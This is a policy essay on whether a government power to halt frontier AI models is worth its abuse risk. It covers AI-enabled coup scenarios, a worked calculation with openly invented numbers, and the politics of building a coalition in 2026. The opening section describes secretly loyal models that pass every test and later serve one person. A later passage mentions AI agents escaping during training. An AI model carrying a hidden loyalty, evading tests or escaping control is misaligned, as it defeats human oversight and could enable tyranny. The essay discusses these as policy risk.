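### How AI could help a small group seize power

The abuse recorded so far is unfair treatment of a company, which is bad but survivable. The catastrophe people fear from government is a regime nobody can remove. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, describes how AI more capable than people could make such a regime possible even in an established democracy.

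Would-be dictators still depend on other people, and many coups fail because soldiers or officials refuse to cooperate. The researchers see three ways AI could remove that obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only him. Someone who runs an AI project could train secretly loyal systems that pass every test, are deployed in the army or the civil service, and later act for the person they are loyal to. Or a few people with exclusive access to the best models could use them for hacking, persuasion, weapons design and strategy until nobody else could resist.

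A head of state is best placed to replace government staff with AI, and a company's leaders are best placed to plant a secret loyalty in a model. Exclusive access to the strongest systems could tempt either to attempt a coup, and they could also work together, so the research counts against leaving either unchecked. The researchers want developers to train models that refuse to help with a coup, outsiders to check models for secret loyalties, and several independent parties to have access to the strongest systems. They also want governments to oversee AI projects more closely, set rules for their own use of AI, and buy critical systems from more than one supplier.

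This makes the Pentagon dispute look more serious. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, both of which would be very useful to a leader who wanted to rule without public consent. But the refusal was a weak protection because the restrictions existed only in the contract. Lin found that Anthropic could not technically enforce them or see how the Pentagon used Claude. Restrictions trained into the model would be stronger, but the Washington court has now held that such restrictions can justify excluding the supplier.

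The same research gives some support to the Pentagon's fear of a "black box", because someone could train a hidden loyalty into the model before delivery, without needing a back door. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each version of Claude before using it, but nobody knows how reliably such tests would catch a loyalty that a skilled developer had tried to hide. This worry applies to every supplier, though, so Michael's argument would have been a good case for auditing them all. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other model of this kind.

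A power to halt frontier models could reduce these dangers or make them worse. It would let officials stop a company whose leaders were planning to use their models to take over. It would also let a president shut down every laboratory except a friendly one, which would create exclusive access by law. Courts, several competing suppliers and soldiers who can refuse orders all make such abuse by a president less likely, but AI could weaken the check from soldiers faster than the other two.

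All this reasoning is about systems that do not fully exist. Historians can study many coups, but none by AI, so the research can show that severe abuse is possible and how it might happen, but not how likely it is.

### A comparison with invented numbers

Supporting a power to halt makes sense if it removes more danger than it adds. That requires four inputs: the chance of an AI catastrophe without the power (*p*), the share of that risk the power would remove (*r*), the chance of severe abuse it would add (*a*), and how bad severe abuse would be compared with the catastrophe (*w*). The power is worth having if

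$$p \times r > a \times w$$

The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose the power to halt frontier models would cut the chance of extinction from AI by one percentage point, from 10% to 9%. Adding one percentage point to the chance of severe abuse would mean that, in one case out of a hundred, granting the power leads to a permanent dictatorship in a society that would otherwise have stayed free.

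The table shows the net benefit, in points of extinction risk, for three guesses about abuse and two views of how bad tyranny is. In the last two columns, 80% of the power already exists, so a new law adds only a fifth of the abuse.

| Abuse added by a wholly new power | Tyranny compared with extinction | Wholly new power | 80% exists, safety benefit shrinks too | 80% exists, full safety benefit |
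|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | Half as bad | +0.75 | +0.15 | +0.95 |
| 0.5 points | Equally bad | +0.50 | +0.10 | +0.90 |
| 1 point | Half as bad | +0.50 | +0.10 | +0.90 |
| 1 point | Equally bad | 0 | 0 | +0.80 |
| 2 points | Half as bad | 0 | 0 | +0.80 |
| 2 points | Equally bad | −1.00 | −0.20 | +0.60 |

If officials can already halt most dangerous models, a new law can do less harm, as people often argue, but it also prevents fewer catastrophes. The fourth column shows that both sides of the comparison shrink together, so the stakes are lower but the answer is the same.

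The argument works only if the law's benefit comes from something officials lack today, such as independent tests for identifying which model to stop. The last column is based on this assumption, and in it the law is worth having even under the most pessimistic guess about abuse.

A law could also reduce abuse by limiting the powers the government already has. Suppose those powers carry a 0.8-point risk of severe abuse, and a new law adds 0.2 points but halves the existing risk by closing the export route. The total would fall to 0.6 points, and the law would be worth passing even if it never prevented a catastrophe. A law that left the export route open would not bring this reduction.

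### Which inputs matter most

The result depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe is. If a wholly new power still cuts the risk by a tenth, it removes five percentage points from a 50% risk, which is more than enough in every row, but only a tenth of a point from a 1% risk, which is too little in every row. Thoughtful people hold beliefs that far apart. The two views of tyranny differ only by a factor of two, so they change the result only when the other inputs nearly balance. Someone who thinks permanent dictatorship is worse than extinction could use a weight of two, and would then accept at most half a point of added risk of abuse in the original example.

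The share of the risk removed can vary just as much. A tenth seems too high for a power to recall one model at a time, since rivals often have a similar model. If a recall power removed only a hundredth of a 10% risk, it would lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, and even the smallest guess about abuse would outweigh that if the power were new. A power over dangerous training and internal tests might remove more, but officials don't already have most of that power, so the "wholly new" column applies.

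In 2026 the administration intervened against frontier developers at least four times: it blacklisted Anthropic, resisted wider access to Mythos, restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. A judge found the blacklisting retaliatory, though other judges rejected that finding for part of it, and the motives for the other interventions are uncertain. Four cases are too few to give a reliable rate of abuse, but they make ordinary abuse look likely over the life of any law. They provide much less evidence about the likelihood of tyranny, which would require officials to overcome the courts, elections and the army's willingness to disobey.

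The estimated probability of abuse should fall if the full appeals court reverses the panel, because officials would have less room to use vague security laws against domestic critics. It should rise if a government ignores an injunction, halts only its critics' models, or starts replacing soldiers with AI systems that take orders from one person. The estimated safety benefit should rise if there is evidence that officials can detect a dangerous training run in time. One well-run halt of a company the government favours should change both estimates, because it would show that officials can recognise a danger and will act even against their own interests.

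Estimates of how much the power adds to the risk of severe abuse should also take unlikely cases into account. Someone who is 90% sure that it adds 0.2 percentage points, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it adds 10, should use the average of 1.18, of which the unlikely case contributes 1 point. With that average, the power in the original example would do more harm than good for anyone who thinks tyranny is as bad as extinction.

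### What the calculation omits

The formula leaves out abuses that fall short of tyranny. Anthropic says the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and other companies may have become quieter as a result. If abuse of this kind had a 50% chance of happening and were a thousandth as bad as extinction, the expected harm would equal 0.05 percentage points of extinction risk. That hardly matters when the power removes a full point of risk, but it would cancel half the benefit of the weak recall power.

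It also leaves out the ways that government abuse could increase the danger from AI. A government that punishes a developer for restricting its models gives other developers a reason to train models with fewer restrictions. Companies that expect unfair treatment may tell officials less about what goes wrong in their labs. If such reactions cut the safety benefit of a wholly new power from one point to half a point, the case that assumes one point of abuse and the milder view of tyranny would go from clearly favourable to break-even.

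The danger from AI also affects the risk of abuse. A frightening AI incident would make the public more willing to accept emergency powers, and a ruler who replaced the army with AI systems would be tempted by dictatorship and would also risk losing control of those systems. But a power to halt could stop a company's leaders from using their models to seize control. This should reduce the abuse figure, and could even make it negative if the company were more likely to seize control than the officials who held the power, and those officials still had to answer to a court.

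## What each position means for political alliances

Safety advocates cannot pass a law on their own, and the allies they find will shape its contents. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will hold 56 seats from January. A law to halt dangerous models will need at least four Republican senators, and many more if Trump vetoes it. After the November elections, a spokesman for Leading the Future, the main political fund opposing strict AI rules, also said that anyone serious about regulation should build a broad coalition, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

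The order against Fable 5 was an early test of who might join an alliance. People had to say whether they objected to the power itself, to how officials had used it, or only to the choice of target.

### The charge that Anthropic had asked for it

As soon as the models went offline, people began telling Anthropic and its defenders that this was the regulation they had wanted. One argued that Amodei, who often warns about China, ought to be pleased that foreigners had lost access. Mowshowitz compared this to burning down someone's house because they had complained of being cold. The charge fails logically, because supporting one kind of rule doesn't commit anyone to every version of it.

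Saunders makes a better version of this argument in *AIPolitics 21*. He accepts that Fable's capabilities triggered the order, not Anthropic's statements, but he thinks Anthropic had made itself the easiest company to single out by telling officials for years how dangerous its models were. In April, Sam Altman had already called Anthropic's cautious release of Mythos "fear-based marketing." If Saunders is right, companies have a reason to say less about danger, and safety advocates could lose some of their best witnesses.

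Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, both critics of AI regulation, suggested that Anthropic might even have won, because the controls would prove unsustainable but the precedent would survive, and the government would have the power to halt models, as Anthropic had been asking. Saunders finds this argument too tidy. It also ignores the tests and public procedures that Anthropic had asked for.

Thierer opposed the order, even though he could have enjoyed the company's trouble. He warned people against judging it by a desire for "payback politics", asked how officials meant to verify everyone who used the model, and saw the order as part of a wider move to centralize control of advanced computing. Dean Ball also opposed it, although he thought the president probably had the authority to issue it. He found it baffling that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would bar British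 people from using American models. He answered the "you asked for this" argument by saying that regulation can take many forms and officials had "picked a very wrong point".

Ball also accused the investor Marc Andreessen of a double standard. By Ball's account, Andreessen had called Biden's reporting requirement an existential threat to American AI, but called the June controls "based" (internet slang for admirable) because they hurt people he hated. Ball's summary is hostile, but the difference between Thierer's reaction and the one Ball describes can still help advocates choose allies. Someone who opposed the order despite disliking Anthropic's politics will probably oppose the next abuse too, whichever company it hits.

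### National-security officials

No group can act faster than the officials who already hold emergency powers, and those officials probably did more than any campaign to change the administration's mind in the spring of 2026. Platformer reported in May that a growing number of federal agencies shared the worries of what David Sacks had once ridiculed as a "doomer industrial complex". The NSA was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's products, so some officials could see for themselves what the model could do.

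National security officials want to keep the strongest models from foreign rivals and to use those models themselves. In return for helping safety advocates, they will probably ask for secrecy, early access and few limits on military use. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how they may treat a supplier that refuses. When Fable went offline, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wrote that some things were more important than "revenue cycles, clickbait, and pre-IPO valuation".

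These officials do not all want the same thing, though. In May some of them were phasing out Anthropic's models while others were giving more agencies access. They worry mainly about hacking and China. Someone who fears losing control of AI can work with them on testing models for dangerous skills, but shouldn't expect them to stop a model the armed forces want.

### Republicans who distrust the technology industry

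Some conservatives want stricter AI rules for reasons that have little to do with extinction. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) quotes Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, who thinks Trump's AI policy is unpopular because Sacks, then his main adviser on it, represented the industry. Toscano wants the president to listen to child-safety campaigners, religious Americans and workers. To win these conservatives' support, a bill may need to cover chatbots for children and lost jobs as well as dangerous models.

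Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri combines several of these views. Saunders describes him as a China hawk who is open to taxing AI companies to benefit workers, and expects his kind of politics to favour a shutdown power. But Hawley rejected Trump's idea that the government should own shares in the laboratories, because it would join "the worst of the big bureaucrats" to a technology monopoly. At least a dozen Republican offices also opposed the idea. These Republicans might accept a regulator more readily than a government that owns part of the industry, but they could also object to any law that gives officials a lot of control over companies.

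Republicans who take up AI safety may have to defy their own president. In February the White House told Utah's Senate leader that a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill, which would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents, had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. In June Fiefia challenged a sitting Republican senator in a primary and won with 69.5% of the vote. Local issues may explain much of that margin, but opposing the White House on AI did not prevent him from winning.

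Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, co-wrote the AI Kill Switch Act and now leads a new House caucus on AI safety with two Democrats. The caucus has more than two dozen members, according to Lau and colleagues. Support from Republicans like Moran would give a law a better chance of lasting, but their voters may limit how much government power they can support. In a June poll reported in Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, voters as a whole feared big technology companies more than big government, but Republicans were split, and very conservative voters feared the government more by 11 points.

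### Democrats who want regulation

Democrats can offer majorities in both chambers and most of the bills. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had previously trained models at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and said in a post that neither company was acting responsibly. Within a day at least 22 elected leaders, most of them Democrats, responded by calling for legislation, according to *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (thinkbigpicture, 2026). Representative Ro Khanna, whose district is in Silicon Valley, called for a federal agency like those that regulate nuclear power and aircraft, and criminal penalties for releasing a model without a certificate.

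*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three serious bills proposed by early December would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast a company's models improve. It is the only one with sponsors from both parties, and its Republican sponsor is Celeste Maloy of Utah.

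In return, Democrats will probably ask advocates to support a broader campaign against the technology industry and the administration. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said after the election that the new majority must protect Americans' "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires". An advocate might agree with him and still worry that presenting a bill on runaway AI as a measure against billionaires will make it harder to win Republican support.

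### The companies and their employees

AI companies know more about the danger than anyone else, and most now say they want some government role. They would like predictable rules, preferably ones that also bind their rivals. Advocates need to work out how much of this support will remain when a rule becomes specific.

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, Reuters reported that month. Earlier in the year, its president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to Leading the Future, which campaigns for lighter rules. His donation gives advocates a good reason to wait and see which bills OpenAI supports, though it doesn't prove that the company's call was insincere, because a firm and its president can disagree.

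Three days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, that companies coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. According to ANI's September report, Altman agreed on the need for pacing and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, while Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed to Meta's decision to delay one of its own models over safety. Trump has opposed slowing down because he thinks China would gain an advantage. The companies that agreed committed mainly to admitting evaluators, the least demanding of the three steps for them.

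The White House accord followed on 29 September. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists the people who signed it with Trump: Altman, Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list; they may have refused or may not have been asked. The accord is voluntary and relies largely on internal and external auditors to assess safety, though it leaves room for later regulation. Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing".

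By December, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force had added a deadline to the voluntary system, telling frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. The Cato Institute had already warned that agreements like these may be "jawboning", in which officials use the threat of sanctions to get promises that no law requires. Signing gave each company a way to stay on good terms with the administration, so the signatures are weak evidence of what the companies would accept from a less friendly administration.

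Employees are another possible ally. In July some of them wrote a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They know about problems that never reach the public, and companies cannot easily replace them. NDTV Profit reports that after Leading the Future helped defeat Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, OpenAI's staff objected so strongly that Brockman backed out of giving the fund another $25 million. Few outside campaigners could have stopped a donation of that size.

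Staff who speak out need legal protection, which Khanna has proposed for all AI engineers and researchers. Many staff would presumably also want advocates to oppose any future order that shuts foreign colleagues out of their own work, as the June order did.

### Free-market and civil-liberties groups

These groups will seldom provide votes for a new power, but they can help improve its limits. The Cato Institute argues that guardrails against government abuse matter as much as guardrails against AI. After the election, Londono saw a chance for a light-touch law that addresses the main concerns, because any bill has to survive Trump's veto (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026).

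Libertarian groups would want a short list of dangers that justify a halt, published evidence and a quick appeal in exchange for not fighting a bill. Advocates who support the power only under legal limits already want most of that. The two sides disagree about how much the law should cover, which could be hard to settle. A law narrow enough for libertarians to accept might leave out training and internal tests, where OpenAI's agents escaped.

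### What the money bought in November

Both sides of the regulation debate spent heavily on the midterm elections. NDTV Profit reports that Public First, which supports stricter regulation, spent more than $63 million, while Leading the Future, on the other side, spent at least $54 million.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter oversight of AI | Light federal rules |
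| Main named backers | Anthropic, Amodei | Greg Brockman, Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 17 | 48 |
| Candidates who won | 10 | 41, with two races not yet called |
| Spending on the Bores primary | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

The win rates are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future gave much of its money to candidates in safe seats. Some of its winners also don't share its aims. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then backed state AI laws. Bores lost even though Public First spent almost twice as much on his race as its rival did. The episode still helped the advocates indirectly by provoking OpenAI's staff.

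Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Anthropic gave half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action. Anthropic made the second of its two $20 million gifts on 21 July, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026), less than six weeks after the government took the company's models offline. Advocates who depend on one laboratory's money will find it harder to answer the charge that they are helping it write rules for its competitors.

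Voters turned against the industry during the campaign, and Democrats took seats in places as Republican as South Carolina. In one exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That figure probably overstates how much people care about halting models, because the question combined AI with data centres. People worry that data centres will raise electricity bills, and voters passed more than 40 local measures to restrict the centres. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) noted just before the election that AI did not yet rank high among the issues deciding people's votes. It also cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two largest AI funds had put only 5% of their direct spending into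 contested general-election races.

### Whether the public trusts anyone with the switch

Most Americans want the government to do more about AI but doubt that it can do it well. Four surveys from 2026 asked about this in different ways. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* measured confidence in the government and in companies. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* asked voters to choose between policies. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* asked about particular rules a week after the June order. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* asked whether the government had done enough.

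| Survey | Dates and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February, 5,119 adults | Confidence in the government "to regulate use of AI effectively" | 67% had little or none |
| Pew Research Center | Same survey | Confidence in companies "to develop and use AI responsibly" | 59% had little or none |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June, 1,007 likely voters | Government-led or company-led safety standards | 62% to 24% for government-led |
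| AI Policy Institute | Same survey | Whether the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch | 86% agreed, 6% disagreed |
| Verasight | 18–19 June, 1,690 adults | Federal authority to block a risky AI system | 80% in favour |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July, 1,320 adults | Whether government has done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI | 68% too little, 8% too much |

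The AI Policy Institute campaigns on AI safety and polled people who had volunteered to join survey panels, so its exact percentages should be read with some caution. None of the questions in the table were about the risk that officials would use the power against their critics. The results therefore show that most people want somebody to be able to stop a dangerous system, but not whether the public would accept an order like the one in June. In the Verasight poll, 89% favoured review by an independent third party, more than favoured federal power to block a model.

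In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54% in 2024 to 74% in 2026, while the Republican share fell from 70% to 61%. Control of the White House passed from Democrats to Republicans in between. People seem to trust the regulator more when their own party runs it, and many would presumably change their minds again after another election.

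### A fast alliance or a slow one

Advocates who want a power to halt soon will seek allies in the White House and the national-security agencies. Their best argument is that Trump will be in office, and able to veto bills, until January 2029. His officials are the only people in the country who can halt a model this winter. The White House has also obtained evaluators' access and a deadline for audits within a few months, while Congress has passed none of the main bills. If uncontrollable systems are two years away, a carefully limited law in 2029 will come too late. On this view, it is better to work with officials and teach them what a dangerous model looks like than to complain about their procedures from outside.

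Part of that argument is factually wrong, because Anthropic and OpenAI, not the White House, promised to admit evaluators. The administration can also drop its deadline as quickly as it set it. But people with short timelines are right to take the point about time seriously.

The case for a slower alliance, with legislators from both parties and groups that distrust the executive, is that both parties now have a reason to accept limits on the power to halt models. Democrats do not want Trump to have that power without limits, and Republicans cannot know who will hold it after the 2028 election. Pew Research Center's figures suggest that this reason will weaken for whichever party wins. If one party controls both Congress and the presidency in 2029, it may see little need to restrain itself, so this alliance also has limited time to act.

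The SAFE AI Act shows how a bill can mix the two approaches badly. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills, and their main complaint is that most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force. But the commerce secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost immediately. If the bill became law in early 2027, Lutnick or his successor would have this power for well over a year before most of the safeguards existed. Advocates could fix this without delaying the power by insisting that the limits on emergency orders take effect on the same day.

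### What silence about abuse would cost

Advocates who want officials' help may be tempted to stay silent when those officials misuse the power to halt models, because criticism can hurt the advocates. The Pentagon held Anthropic's public complaints against the company, and a small policy institute has less to bargain with than a company whose models the government wants.

But silence also hurts advocates, who are asking the public to believe them when they call a model dangerous, often on evidence that few outsiders can check. If they excuse an order that looks like punishment, people will reasonably suspect that their next warning is political too. Critics like Thierer and Ball would have less reason to work with them, and employees might hesitate to bring them information that officials could use against a laboratory that is out of favour.

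Anthropic's dealings with the administration continued after the company spoke up. It protested on the night of the June order, had both models back within three weeks, and signed the accord in September. Advocates could further lower the risk of speaking up by publishing, before the next halt, the evidence they think any halt requires. They could then judge each order by the same list, whichever company it affects, and criticise a bad one without proving what officials were thinking.

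### The risk of becoming one party's cause

In the last week of the midterm campaign, Democrats bought $4 million of advertisements about AI to use against Republicans in key House races (Curi, 2026, *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*). *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) describes the party turning anxiety about AI into a rallying cry for the next presidential race. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Public First with a former Republican congressman, told Politico that the issue will test candidates from both parties in 2028 (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*).

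Voters are less divided than the politicians. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted the off switch. The gap is wider on questions about how things are going now. About three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), and few people think either party would handle it better. Republicans may agree with Democrats about what the rules should be but be reluctant to criticise their own president's record. That would leave room for a bipartisan law, provided its supporters don't present it as criticism of him.

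If safety becomes a Democratic cause, a law could still pass in 2029 with a Democratic president and enough votes in the Senate. But it might not last. A statute is much harder to repeal than an executive order like Biden's, but a hostile president can appoint people who decline to enforce it. Avoiding Democrats to look neutral would be worse, since most of the available votes are theirs.

Much therefore depends on a few Republicans. Jay Obernolte, who helped write the original FRONTIER Act, has not signed on to the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking. Moran argued in December that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards if it wants to win in 2028. He needs colleagues to join him while a Republican White House is still writing letters opposing bills like Fiefia's.
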